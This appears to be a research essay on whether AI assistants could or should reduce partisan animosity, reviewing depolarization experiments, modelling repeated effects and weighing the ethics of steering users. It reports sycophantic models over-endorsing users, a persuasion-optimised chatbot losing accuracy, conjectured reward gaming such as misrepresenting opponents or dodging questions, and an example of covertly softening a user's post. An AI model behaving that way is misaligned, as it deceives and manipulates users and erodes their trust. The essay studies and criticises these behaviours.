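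More extreme opinions don't necessarily bring more hostility, but research on personal conflicts gives some reason to expect it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In experiments with 2,405 people, one conversation with a sycophantic AI made participants less willing to repair a conflict and more convinced they were right. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, the researchers think this happened because the AI's answers were less likely to mention the other person's perspective. An assistant that answered political questions the same way would leave out the explanations of opponents' beliefs that several of the depolarizing treatments supply.

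The effect of sycophantic AI on relationships may build up with use. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying Over Time* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues) reports five studies of 3,075 people, one lasting three weeks, in which sycophantic AI changed how users approached the people closest to them. If users start to find talking to a friend effortful, they presumably find talking to a political opponent even more so.

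But a small experiment points the other way. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 83 people used a chatbot to prepare for an online discussion with another person. The chatbot supported their view, opposed it or stayed balanced. Those with the supportive chatbot later used more agreeable language with their human partner, perhaps because people who feel confident in their opinion have less need to defend it. Those with the opposing chatbot changed their opinions more but trusted the chatbot less. The groups averaged fewer than 30 people, so the finding needs a larger test, but it resembles the Reddit result, in which comments became more partisan and slightly more polite.

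It isn't clear what users want. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* describes a survey of about 2,000 people in 70 countries in which 77% wished AI offered more alternative viewpoints and corrections. But Rathje and colleagues' participants chose the agreeable chatbot when they had the option. People may sincerely want to hear the other side in general but still dislike being contradicted on a topic like abortion.

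### An assistant with no aim

A developer might try to avoid the question by giving an assistant no goal regarding polarization. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) is the closest test of such a default. In its experiment, 4,088 Americans each chatted with one of six widely used models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters discussed policy proposals, and the rest talked about travel. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone.

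About 44% of those who discussed US political issues said the conversation had changed their views. On average, opinions shifted in the same directions as in earlier deliberative polls, including the America in One Room weekend. Hewitt and colleagues see this match as a good sign because many people consider deliberation a fair way to change minds.

Unlike the deliberative polls, however, the chatbots did not bring people's opinions closer together. On scales from 0 to 10, the polls had narrowed the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican by 0.31 points. After the chatbot conversations, the gap was 0.03 points wider, which is indistinguishable from no change. The spread (standard deviation) of opinions on the political questions grew by 0.11 points, but this did not differ significantly from the change among people who had talked about travel (p = 0.07). So ordinary chatbots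 may polarize opinions slightly or not at all, and there is no sign that they reduce polarization by default.

A more hopeful analysis by Burn-Murdoch, a Financial Times journalist, found that all the major chatbots nudge people away from extreme positions. UnHerd (2026) called his method "at best, questionable". Hewitt and colleagues' experiment is stronger evidence about users because it had a control group and measured the same people's opinions before and after they talked to a chatbot.

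One possible reason for the difference is that a chatbot's position matters less than how it responds to each user. A model can give moderate answers to a survey and still give liberals liberal arguments and conservatives conservative ones. The average opinion might then hardly move while people on each side became more convinced. A test for political bias that only asks the model for its opinions would not detect this.

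An assistant without a political aim can therefore still have political effects. Someone has to decide whether it volunteers counterarguments and whether it softens an angry email about a neighbor's campaign sign. If those choices are based on user ratings, the assistant will probably tend to agree with users. Whether this unintended influence would justify influencing people on purpose is a separate question. Measuring the influence also requires choosing a comparison. The same assistant could look harmless compared with a chat about travel, disappointing compared with a weekend of deliberation, and quite good compared with an hour on X.

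## What would an assistant need to do to keep animosity low?

An assistant would have to keep renewing its effect, because most of the warmth gained from a single treatment disappears within a week or two. Even if it did this daily, the gain would probably level off at a few points. If a developer rewarded the assistant for lowering a polarization score, the score could also fall for bad reasons, such as users coming to like their own party less.

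### Adding up repeated doses

Suppose each dose, such as a short conversation, adds e points of warmth toward the other party, and a share r of the accumulated warmth survives until the next dose. The first dose brings the level to e. Just before the second dose, er is left, and the second dose raises the level to e + er. After many doses the level is

e + er + er² + er³ + …

Older doses contribute less and less, so the total approaches a limit:

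peak = e ÷ (1 − r)

The low point, just before each new dose, is r times the peak.

The following numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. *Why Depolarization is Hard* found an average immediate effect of 5.4 points, and Dartmouth reports that 75% of the effect was gone after a week. For weekly doses, e is therefore 5.4 and r is 0.25. The peak is then 5.4 ÷ 0.75, or 7.2 points, and the level falls to 1.8 before the next dose. The third dose already brings the level to 7.1.

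For daily doses, r is the share of warmth left after one day. If warmth fades at a steady rate and 25% is left after seven days, r is the seventh root of 0.25, or about 0.82. The peak is then 5.4 ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 30 points.

A gain of 30 points is implausible. Americans' average rating of the other party was 20.6 in 2024, so a daily chat would lift it above 50, higher than it was in 1978. Under the formula, more than 22 of those points would come in the first week. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* altered people's feeds for months and narrowed the gap between in-party and out-party warmth by 1.5 points. That result doesn't refute the formula, because a day of slightly different posts is a much weaker intervention than a conversation. At the same rate of fading, adding 0.27 points a day would maintain a 1.5-point effect.

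The experiments on stacking and boosters are better evidence against simple addition. If effects simply added, two treatments in one sitting would double the effect from 5.4 to 10.8 points, since the first would have no time to fade. An increase that large would probably be detectable in an experiment with 3,500 people, but stacking brought no significant gain. The strength of the booster evidence depends on when people answered the survey. Simple addition predicts that people who got a booster will be 5.4 points warmer right afterward than those who had only the first dose. A week later, the predicted difference is only about 1.4 points, which would be hard to detect.

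### An effect with a ceiling

A saturating model fits these results better. In this model, each dose closes a fixed share k of the distance between a person's current level and a ceiling C:

new level = old level + k × (C − old level)

A dose therefore does a lot for someone whose earlier warmth has faded and little for someone who had a dose an hour ago. With fading between doses, the peak becomes

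peak = kC ÷ (1 − r(1 − k))

Nobody knows the value of C. If it were 7 points, k would have to be 0.77 for the first dose to add 5.4 points. A second dose in the same sitting would then add only 1.2 points, which is small enough that the stacking experiment could have missed it.

| Schedule | Simple addition: peak | Simple addition: low point | Ceiling of 7: peak | Ceiling of 7: low point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
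| Weekly | 7.2 | 1.8 | 5.7 | 1.4 |
| Daily | 30 | 25 | 6.6 | 5.5 |

If the effect has a ceiling, daily doses hardly raise the peak, but they stop the effect from fading between doses. The gain still depends on continued use. A week after the last dose, a gain of 6.6 points would have shrunk to 1.7.

Doses might also weaken as the novelty wears off. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some versions were friendly, and others were cool and formal. In the first session, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the formal ones, but by the twentieth session this advantage had shrunk by 62%. If an assistant's effect on political warmth shrank as much, the daily peak under the 7-point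 ceiling would fall from 6.6 to 4.9. Helpfulness ratings stayed stable, however, so a treatment that works by informing people may weaken less than one that relies on being engaging.

In both models, doses arrive on schedule. But someone may use an assistant every day, mostly for recipes and spreadsheets, and ask about politics only once a month. She would then get one dose a month, and the effect of each would be almost gone before the next. To keep her animosity low, the assistant would have to bring up politics unasked or work kind remarks about the other party into answers about something else.

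### Good scores for bad reasons

Developers can train a model with a reward, a number that rises when its output has the desired effect. The closest experiment to rewarding an assistant for reducing polarization is in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which chatbots tried to change the political opinions of 76,977 people in the United Kingdom. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one the second model scored highest.

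For the open-source chatbots, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points but lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points, even though nobody had rewarded inaccuracy. The drop in accuracy probably came from making more factual claims in each conversation, since telling one chatbot to make up facts did not make it significantly more persuasive. A reward for lower polarization could also have side effects, especially if the score is the gap between in-party and out-party warmth.

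An assistant could shrink that gap by making users colder toward their own party. Researchers have observed this as a side effect, most clearly with the disagreeing ally that Kim and colleagues tested. Their agreeing opponent mainly raised out-party warmth, but it also lowered in-party warmth by 1 point. In-party warmth fell by about 1 point in the second study of *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, too. A developer could remove the incentive to lower in-party warmth by rewarding out-party warmth alone, but the assistant could still raise that score by misleading people.

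For example, an assistant could describe political opponents as more moderate than they are. A system that tried all four partners from Kim and colleagues' experiment and kept the most effective one would choose the agreeing opponent, whether or not real opponents agree. Researchers have observed that a misleadingly agreeable opponent can lower the score, but it is conjecture that a trained assistant would adopt this tactic.

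Avoiding politics is another possible shortcut, though this one is entirely conjecture. The perfect-day conversations raised warmth more reliably than political ones, so an assistant rewarded for warmth might learn to change the subject. If a user asked how two school board candidates differ, the assistant might give a vague sentence about each and mention when the polls open.

The assistant could also lead people to disengage from politics. Someone who stops following politics may be less angry at the other party, but they also know less when they vote. So far there is little evidence of this, though people who talked to the disagreeing ally were slightly less willing to discuss politics with their own side again, by 0.23 points on a five-point scale. The average animosity score could even fall without anyone's feelings changing, if the most hostile users got annoyed and left.

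### Four designs

This table lists several ways a developer could build an assistant to reduce partisan animosity. The effects are guesses based on the closest experiments.

| Design | What the assistant does | Likely effect on out-party warmth | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden goal | Tries to reduce animosity without telling users | Perhaps 1 to 2 points during use, as with altered feeds | Accuracy of answers, and trust once users find out |
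| Disclosed default | Does the same, but with a notice and an off switch | Similar among people who leave it on | How many people switch it off, and how hostile they are |
| Tool users choose | Offers a conversation with a simulated opponent | Roughly 4 to 12 points right after use, but little across all users | Who uses it, how often, and the average effect on everyone offered it |
| Accurate descriptions, no goal | Gives survey evidence when a user asks what opponents think | A few points where users exaggerate their opponents' extremity | Errors in users' beliefs, in both directions |

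Telling users about the goal may not weaken the effect much. Kim and colleagues cite evidence that treatment effects stay largely the same when researchers reveal an experiment's purpose. But people may tolerate more in a ten-minute survey than from an assistant they rely on every day. If the most hostile users switch the default off, it would mainly reach the people who need it least.

The optional tool has the strongest evidence for a large immediate effect, but its total effect depends on how many people use it. If 5% of users (an invented figure) had a conversation each week and gained 10 points from it, the average gain across all users would be half a point before any fading. Its success is also easy to overstate, because people who choose to talk to an opponent were probably friendlier to begin with. A fair test would compare everyone offered the tool with everyone not offered it.

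Accurate descriptions of opponents reduce animosity only when people think worse of them than the facts justify. Democrats greatly underestimate Republicans' concern for the environment, so correct figures would probably make them warmer toward Republicans. On other subjects, a user may find opponents' views worse than expected, and the truth could then increase animosity. This is a drawback if the aim is warmth, but it also means that the assistant has no incentive to flatter anyone. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* suggests that bots matched to real survey data would correct beliefs better than the bots it tested.

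Information may also have a more lasting effect than pleasant contact. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the opinion change from conversations with one chatbot remained after a month, which is longer than warmth usually lasts. But beliefs about opponents could fade at a different rate from policy opinions, so a follow-up study would need to measure how long changes in those beliefs last.

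### A trial to compare them

A trial could recruit Democrats and Republicans who already use an AI assistant and randomly assign them to six groups. Four groups would each get one of the designs above, all built on the same model. A control group would get that model unchanged. The sixth group would get the disclosed default for one day and the control version after that. Kirk and colleagues used a similar comparison, with 1,506 people who talked to the chatbot only once, to separate the effect of repeated use from that of a first encounter.

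Participants would use the assistants for six months, then everyone would use the control version for three more. Researchers would survey them before the start and after one week, one month, three months and six months. If warmth stopped rising after the first week despite regular use, that would be evidence that the effects reach a ceiling rather than simply adding up. Researchers would survey participants again one week, one month and three months after the switch to measure how much of any gain lasted.

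The hidden design poses a practical problem because participants have to consent. They could agree in advance to use an assistant that might influence their political attitudes in ways the researchers would explain only at the end. This would make the goal less hidden than in a real product, but researchers could ask people before and after the explanation how much they trust the assistant.

The main outcome should be out-party warmth, with in-party warmth reported separately. Some questions should come in a seemingly unrelated survey, to limit demand effects. Participants should also estimate opponents' views on a range of issues, choose whether to talk to a real opponent, and answer questions about undemocratic practices and political violence.

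*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* recommends monitoring for unintended harm, which here would include checking whether assistants take any of the possible shortcuts. Fact-checkers could review a sample of each assistant's political answers and count how often it dodges a question. Surveys could track political knowledge, attention to the news and intention to vote. Dependence on the assistant should be monitored too. Kirk and colleagues found that people's sadness when their conversations ended rose by about 1.9 points a week on average, and was 6 points higher with the friendly chatbots than with the formal ones. An assistant that uses a warm tone to calm people could therefore also make them more attached to it.

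A comparison of two groups would need about 2,000 people in each at the final survey to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.5-point difference in ratings of the other party. This estimate uses figures from the fifth synthetic contact study, in which those ratings had a standard deviation of about 24 points and correlated 0.71 with people's earlier ratings. The correlation would probably be weaker over six months, so 2,500 per group is a safer target. Researchers might have to recruit twice as many people to allow for dropout. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* received 16,823 responses to its first survey and only 3,739 to its last, although about 89% of the participants in the four-week chatbot study finished it.

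Even a trial of this size couldn't rank designs whose effects on warmth differ by half a point, because that would take nearly 18,000 people in each group. It could still distinguish them by their other effects. If the hidden and disclosed versions produced similar warmth, the developer would have little practical reason for secrecy. If accurate descriptions produced about as much warmth as the disclosed default and left people with a truer picture of their opponents, the developer would gain little by giving the assistant a goal for users' feelings.

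## Is less partisan animosity always better?

Reducing partisan animosity is worthwhile when the animosity comes from false beliefs or makes people treat opponents unfairly. It is harder to defend when people are angry about a real injustice. Psychologists have found that members of disadvantaged groups who have more friendly contact with advantaged groups tend to be slightly less likely to demand equality, but something other than contact may explain this.

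### The case for reducing it

People who dislike the other party sometimes treat its supporters badly in everyday life. Alam and Gill cite research in which partisans rejected members of the other party as employees, dates and scholarship winners, and spent less time at holiday gatherings with relatives who supported it. A student who loses a scholarship because her application mentions a political club has a legitimate complaint, whatever anyone thinks of her party.

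Animosity may also make a country harder to govern. People who feel more of it are less willing to compromise and tend to trust the government only when their own party runs it. According to Alam and Gill, distrust of the other party can lead people to ignore health guidelines, as some did during the COVID-19 pandemic, or to keep schools closed longer than necessary. Much of this evidence is correlational, though, and in American experiments, warmer feelings toward the other party have done little to increase support for democracy.

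Less hostile people might also see their opponents more accurately. In *Challenge Yields Experimental Interventions to Strengthen U.S. Democracy*, Robb Willer suggested to Hendrix (2022) that partisans' exaggerated stereotypes probably come from animosity as well as from following separate media. A Democrat who hates Republicans may readily believe that most of them want violence. But false beliefs could also cause hatred, in which case correcting them would be the more direct remedy.

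The philosopher Robert Talisse makes a moral argument that doesn't depend on any of these effects. Citizens of a democracy share power as equals, so they owe each other civic respect even when they think the other side is badly wrong. This duty has more to do with how people treat their opponents than with how they feel about them. Someone who rates the other party at 10 degrees can still defend its supporters' right to vote and to win, while someone who rates it at 50 may not object when his own party closes those supporters' polling places. Talisse's argument therefore supports promoting fair treatment more than promoting warmth.

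Alam and Gill write that they have found no evidence that mutual hatred has benefits, whereas disagreement about policy can help people find better solutions. But their own theory allows an objection, because they describe partisan animosity as a form of blame, and people sometimes deserve blame.

### When anger fits the facts

In *The Aptness of Anger*, the philosopher Amia Srinivasan argues that anger can be a fitting response to a moral wrong even if it does no good. She begins with a 1965 Cambridge Union debate between James Baldwin and William F. Buckley Jr. over whether the American dream had come at the expense of Black Americans. In her view, whether Baldwin had reason to be angry doesn't depend on whether his anger would win over Buckley's admirers.

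Srinivasan is responding to the counterproductivity critique, which Hildebrand and Jackson describe as the claim that people should avoid anger because it gets in the way of putting wrongs right. Under this critique, someone who has suffered an injustice may have to choose between giving up anger that fits the facts and keeping it at the risk of harming their own cause. Srinivasan considers this dilemma an injustice in itself, which she calls "affective injustice".

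The argument applies to some partisan anger. Suppose officials wrongly cancel a woman's voter registration, and she is furious with the party that ordered it. A film about friendly opponents might lower her animosity by 10 points, but it wouldn't restore her registration.

But both parties' supporters think they have been wronged, and their anger alone can't settle who is right. A Republican who believes that Democrats stole the 2020 election may feel as much outrage as the woman who really lost her vote. *Haters gonna hate* (Bertram, 2019) finds Srinivasan's argument persuasive but points out that judging whether anger is apt requires an independent theory of morality. Srinivasan's argument therefore defends only anger at real wrongs, and the parties disagree about which wrongs are real.

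The reason for the anger may matter as well. According to *Oppositional Anger* (Fakhoury, 2021), Srinivasan holds that counterproductive anger is apt only if the person is angry because of the fact that justifies it. Suppose a governor closes polling places to keep opponents from voting. A man who is angry about the closures meets this condition, but a man who is angry only because he can't stand her accent doesn't. Fakhoury rejects the condition, but if it is correct, a lot of partisan animosity probably fails it, because people can dislike a rival party much as baseball fans dislike a rival team.

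Even apt anger at a governor doesn't automatically justify coldness toward the tens of millions who support her party. Some of them may not know about the closures, and others may oppose them. Those who knew and voted for her anyway bear some responsibility, but a thermometer rating of "Republicans" or "Democrats" doesn't separate them from the rest.

### Tension and unequal sides

Calm can also hide injustice. In *Letter from Birmingham Jail*, King (1963) criticizes people who agree with the goal of civil rights but object to direct action. He writes that they prefer a peace "which is the absence of tension" to one "which is the presence of justice".

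King wanted sit-ins and marches to create enough tension that a community which had refused to negotiate would have to. If researchers had surveyed Birmingham with feeling thermometers in 1963, they would probably have found more hostility after the marches than before, and by that measure alone the marches would have looked like a failure.

But King was defending tension, not hatred. He opposed violent tension and called the kind he wanted ["constructive, nonviolent tension"]. People can sit at a segregated lunch counter without hating its owner, so someone could consistently want less animosity and just as much protest. Protesters can't control how others react, though, and the people whose privileges they threaten may come to hate them.

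Kreiss and McGregor (2023), in *A review and provocation*, argue that movements for equality, such as Black Lives Matter, often increase polarization because they threaten the status of dominant groups. They say researchers who treat polarization as the central problem value social cohesion over equality. They add that in the less polarized past that many scholars look back on, both parties generally upheld white authoritarian rule in the South, a compromise that ignored the rights of Black citizens.

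Kreiss and McGregor also object to treating the two sides as equivalent. A feeling thermometer gives the same score to someone who despises white supremacists and someone who despises racial justice activists. Kreiss and McGregor would rather judge groups by their support for the rule of law, protected rights and elections. By this standard, they see the greater threat on the American right, citing the attack on the Capitol and Republican leaders who questioned the 2020 result.

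The best reply starts from their own concession that polarization becomes a problem when opposing groups no longer accept each other as legitimate or trust each other to hold fair elections. A movement can also increase animosity without needing it. If the Birmingham marches worked because they disrupted business and drew attention to segregation, then white residents' hatred of the marchers did not help the marches succeed. Less of that hatred would have been welcome, but calming the marchers might have kept them at home. So whether reducing animosity helps or hurts a movement may depend on whose animosity is reduced.

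### Does harmony weaken demands for change?

Psychologists have studied this question mainly among ethnic groups and sexual minorities. They worry that contact with a more powerful group may reduce a disadvantaged group's sense of injustice, and with it the group's motivation to protest, petition, or take other collective action to improve its position.

In the best-known experiment, Saguy, Tausch and colleagues (2009), in *The Irony of Harmony*, put students into two groups and gave one group the power to distribute course credits. Before it did so, members of the two groups discussed either what they had in common or how they differed. In the powerless group, students who had discussed similarities expected fairer treatment than those who had discussed differences. But the powerful group favored itself after either kind of conversation, according to the Association for Psychological Science's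 *The Irony of Harmony*.

The experiment compared two kinds of conversation, so it doesn't show whether talking about similarities makes people more trusting than not talking at all. Saguy and colleagues also surveyed Israeli Arabs. Those with more Jewish friends saw Jews as fairer, and those who saw Jews as fairer supported social change less. But Arabs who already thought Jews were fair may have found it easier to make Jewish friends.

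Hässler, Ullrich and colleagues (2020), in *A large-scale test of the link between intergroup contact and support for ...*, surveyed 12,997 people in 69 countries. They used several measures of contact and of support for change, and calculated the correlation between the two in 600 ways. (Cis-heterosexual people are heterosexuals whose gender identity matches the sex assigned to them at birth.)

| Group | Average correlation between contact and support for change | Lowest and highest |
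|---|---|---|
| Ethnic majorities | 0.20 | 0.01 to 0.46 |
| Cis-heterosexual people | 0.23 | −0.11 to 0.43 |
| Ethnic minorities | −0.04 | −0.28 to 0.21 |
| LGBTIQ+ people | −0.09 | −0.37 to 0.15 |

More contact between groups was linked to more support for equality among members of advantaged groups and slightly less among members of disadvantaged groups. The positive links were much stronger than the negative ones. If contact caused both, it might increase support for equality overall, especially where the advantaged group is larger. But Hässler and colleagues warn that allies have little to join if disadvantaged people stop protesting.

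In both kinds of group, people who had more contact with the other group were more willing to work in solidarity with it for equality. This is encouraging, but the question that measured this also captures whether people like the idea of working with the other group. A minority member could agree because he enjoys the company rather than because he wants more change.

*Meta-Analysis of the “Ironic” Effects of Intergroup Contact* (Reimer and Sengupta, 2022) pooled 98 studies of 213,085 members of disadvantaged groups. The first column of results shows the average correlation with contact. The other two columns come from studies that measured both good and bad experiences with the advantaged group, and show the link with each kind, holding the other constant.

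| Outcome | Contact | Positive contact | Negative contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived injustice | −0.07 | −0.05 | 0.14 |
| Collective action | −0.06 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| Support for policies to repair inequality | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

A correlation of −0.07 is very weak. Contact would account for about half of one percent of the differences between people in how much injustice they see. The link was stronger (−0.13) in the studies closest to the original theory, which asked adults directly about good experiences, such as time spent with friends from the advantaged group. Still, Reimer and Sengupta estimate that roughly a quarter to a third of all studies would find a positive link between contact and perceived injustice.

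The last two columns suggest a different explanation. Once Reimer and Sengupta accounted for negative contact, positive contact no longer had a clear link with any of the three outcomes. People with more good experiences also tend to have fewer bad ones. A Turkish German with friendly colleagues may report less discrimination because he has met less of it, not because their friendliness has blinded him to it. His case differs from that of the students who trusted a group that then shortchanged them.

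Cause and effect are uncertain because 126 of the 140 samples were surveyed only once. Committed activists might avoid making friends in the advantaged group, or wealth might both bring people more such friends and protect them from discrimination. Reimer and Sengupta also could not rule out publication bias.

The benefits of contact may also be small. *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* (Lowe, 2025) reviewed 41 preregistered experiments and found an average benefit of about a tenth of a standard deviation. The correlation of −0.07 between contact and support for change corresponds to a difference of roughly 0.14 standard deviations between two groups of equal size. If contact caused the lower support, that drawback would be about as large as the benefit. But Lowe's figure comes from experiments, while the correlation comes mostly from surveys and may not reflect an effect of contact at all.

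Discussing the inequality during friendly contact could also prevent the problem. Shum (2025) describes experiments in which the advantaged partner openly condemned the inequality. In one, friendly contact did not weaken intentions to take collective action, and in others it strengthened them. *Need Satisfaction in Intergroup Contact* likewise recommends that contact programs give disadvantaged people a voice as well as promote acceptance.

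### From ethnic groups to political parties

The contact studies define a disadvantaged group as one with less status, power or resources than the other group. Democrats and Republicans don't fit this definition well. They take turns in power, both parties have rich and poor supporters, and people can change party much more easily than ethnicity. When a Democrat and a Republican on a school board become friends, neither has obviously given up a claim to equal treatment.

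Kreiss and McGregor emphasize that party overlaps with race, religion, class and where people live. If a Black Democrat and a white Republican discuss policing, they also belong to unequal racial groups. A treatment that has them focus on what they share might reduce both the Republican's hostility and the Democrat's sense of injustice. Several of the strongest treatments for partisan animosity, including the text about a common national identity, emphasize similarities. An average across all Democrats could hide such a change among Black Democrats.

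Two studies offer some reassurance that reducing partisan animosity doesn't make people less politically active. In the nine-country experiment, writing about similarities made people warmer toward opponents without reducing their intention to vote. Participants in the America in One Room weekend seemed to become more politically engaged. But neither result rules out a loss of interest in protest, which takes more effort than voting and depends more on anger.

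Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning a depolarizing treatment and then asking members of disadvantaged groups how much discrimination they see and whether they would sign a petition or join a march. An experiment with about 800 people from such groups in each condition would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 0.14 standard deviations. Until someone runs it, the contact research is a good reason to look for this side effect but weak evidence that depolarization causes it.

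### Mistaken and well-founded animosity

Hendrix thinks that "a high degree of animosity against fascists is a good thing" and that people naturally dislike a group that wants to take away their vote. He also thinks reducing partisan animosity may give people time to deal with deeper conflicts. These views are compatible if much of the animosity between ordinary Democrats and Republicans is mistaken.

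Less partisan animosity is better in some cases. Willer told Hendrix that average support for partisan violence is about 10 on a 100-point scale, while people guess that it is about 40 among their opponents. When people learn the real figure from researchers, their own support for violence falls, and the change tends to last.

An invented number helps separate the two kinds of animosity. Suppose every 10 points of support for violence that people attribute to their opponents adds 2 points to their animosity. Someone who guesses 40 then has 8 points of animosity from this belief. If the true figure is 10, only 2 of those points have a basis in fact:

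mistaken part = 2 × (40 − 10) ÷ 10 = 6 points

Correcting the belief would remove the 6 points and leave the other 2. It would also make someone who had guessed 5 a little more hostile. Accuracy, unlike warmth, is therefore a goal with a natural stopping point. A heartwarming film may lower both parts without viewers learning anything about how many of their opponents support violence.

Real cases are harder to classify. Polls find that most Republicans deny that Joe Biden legitimately won in 2020, so a Democrat who believes this about them is right. But she may be wrong about their reasons. Willer thinks most of them would say that a party should accept a fair defeat, but sources they trust have told them that this election was rigged. If he is right, many of these voters are misinformed about the election but still believe in democracy.

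That explanation doesn't excuse politicians who know better. Willer cited a FiveThirtyEight analysis in which fewer than 20% of major Republican nominees in the 2022 midterms endorsed the 2020 election result. A Democrat's animosity could be partly mistaken toward Republican voters but well founded toward some of their leaders. Corrections should distinguish voters from politicians, because a reassuring statistic about voters could otherwise make people worry too little about politicians.

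Other hostility involves no factual mistake about opponents. A man who thinks abortion is killing and a neighbor who disagrees may each know exactly what the other believes. Whether either is right to think less of the other depends on the morality of abortion, which a survey can't settle. They can still learn each other's reasons, and Talisse's civic respect would require them to accept each other's equal say. Even well-founded dislike can go too far, for example if the man refuses to hire his neighbor's daughter.

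### Making conflict constructive

People could try to handle conflict better instead of trying to reduce it. Jonathan Stray proposes this aim for recommender systems, such as the algorithms that rank social media feeds. King had a similar aim, since he wanted tension that would lead to negotiation.

Alam and Gill's account of blame suggests how this could work. Blame often includes a wish to change the person who did wrong. When blame is very hostile, that wish can turn into a wish to humiliate the person or take revenge, but when blame is less hostile, it can lead to respectful persuasion. A tenant who is still angry about the heating but no longer wants to ruin her landlord may be more likely to organize the other tenants and negotiate.

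The two aims can lead to different rankings in a social media feed. A system designed only to calm users might push down both an angry post about a police shooting and a post that calls all police officers animals. Kreiss and McGregor warn that limiting emotional content can hurt movements for equality, because those movements rely on moral appeals. A system designed for constructive conflict would need to distinguish anger about an act from contempt for a group, so that it could keep the first post visible and push down the second. Making that distinction is harder than detecting a furious tone.

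Measuring success would also take more than a thermometer. A trial could track several outcomes:

| Outcome | Possible measure |
|---|---|
| Fair treatment | Whether people give opponents the same opportunities as allies |
| Accuracy | Errors about opponents' views, in both directions |
| Equal rights | Support for opponents' right to vote, organize and take office |
| Engagement | Whether people choose to talk or negotiate with an opponent |
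| Ability to demand change | Perceived injustice and collective action, especially in disadvantaged groups |
| Violence | Threats, and support for using force |

Thermometer ratings would still be useful as a warning sign, since a sudden fall could mean contempt is spreading. But a trial could succeed without raising them. If people stayed as cold toward the other party but stopped threatening its supporters and began negotiating with them, most of the practical harm would be gone. Conversely, ratings might rise while members of a minority became less willing to report discrimination.

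Deciding what counts as constructive is difficult. Powerful people can call any effective protest destructive, and the moderates King criticized supported his goal while objecting to his methods. Researchers who asked only whether a dispute was polite would repeat the moderates' mistake. They could instead ask people on both sides whether they had been able to make their case and whether the other side had responded to it. These answers would be subjective too, but a large difference between the stronger and weaker sides' answers would reveal a problem that an average warmth score could hide.

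## May an AI assistant steer users' political feelings?

An assistant may correct a user's facts and offer her calmer wording, but it shouldn't secretly change her political feelings. The published rules of OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies that make ChatGPT and Claude, support both points. European and American law is more permissive and would probably allow most secret attempts to calm people down.

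Steering means shaping a user's attitudes to bring about an outcome the user didn't ask for. It can be wrong even if less animosity would be good, because a good goal doesn't justify every way of reaching it. For example, a doctor may be right that a patient should drink less, but that doesn't entitle her to water down his whisky.

### One angry post

Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant to make this post punchier before she publishes it: "The Republicans on the county board just cut the library budget in half. They hate kids, and so does everyone who voted for them." According to the county's website, the cut was 15%. The assistant could respond in at least four ways.

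| Response | What she gets |
|---|---|
| Do as asked | A sharper post that still says "in half" |
| Correct the error | A sharper post that says 15%, with a note about the change |
| Offer a calmer draft | The sharper post, plus a second version that attacks the cut but not the voters |
| Soften without saying so | One post in which "They hate kids" has become "I wish they had thought about our kids", presented as the punchier version |

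An assistant that does what the user asks isn't steering her. Correcting her error may calm her a little, since a 15% cut is less outrageous than a cut of half, but that is a by-product. If she had written 15% and the true cut was half, the same policy would require the assistant to correct her, even though the correction would make her angrier. Offering a calmer draft is an attempt to change the tone, but she can ignore it. If the assistant softens her writing without telling her, she doesn't know there was anything to decide.

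The example works equally well with the parties reversed. A Republican might write that the Democrats on the board doubled the property tax when they actually raised it by 15%.

### Manipulation, paternalism and nudging

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is Anthropic's description of the values it wants Claude to have, and the company uses it in training. It defines manipulation as influencing someone's beliefs or actions through illegitimate means that "bypass their rational agency". Legitimate means include evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant.

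By this definition, an assistant can make someone feel warmer toward the other party without manipulating her. Suppose one Republican on the board voted against the cut and reads to children at the library on Saturdays. Mentioning him might soften her view of Republicans, and it would be a fair response to her claim that they all hate kids. But if the assistant mentioned him without saying that the other five Republicans voted for the cut, it would mislead her by selective emphasis, which the constitution treats as deception.

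Softening her post without telling her is deceptive, because she thinks she is getting a punchier one. It may also be manipulative, because milder wording could change how she feels about Republicans without giving her any reason to. In the research on AI auto-complete described earlier, suggestions shifted people's views even when people ignored them.

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choices for their own good. An assistant acts paternalistically if it softens a user's post insulting her Republican neighbors because she would regret it in the morning. Softening the post to spare the neighbors isn't paternalistic, because the benefit goes to other people. Most of the supposed benefits of lower animosity also go to others, so the usual objection to paternalism, that adults may run their own lives, doesn't settle whether an assistant should help someone insult her neighbors.

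Protecting other people can justify limits on what an assistant will write, but rarely justifies hiding them. Similarly, a newspaper editor can refuse to print a letter she finds too abusive, but she shouldn't rewrite it and print it under the sender's name.

A nudge, a term popularized by the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, changes how options are presented without removing any or making them much harder to choose. A school cafeteria that puts fruit at eye level is nudging its students. An assistant nudges the woman if it shows the calmer draft first. This is fairly harmless if the sharper draft is right below it, but less so if she has to ask three times to get it.

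### Could the assistant admit it?

An influence passes the publicity test if someone could openly defend it to the people it affects. The idea goes back at least to Immanuel Kant. Askell and colleagues include a similar rule of thumb in the constitution. If Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling someone about an attempt to influence them, or expects them to be upset when they find out, that is a warning sign of manipulation.

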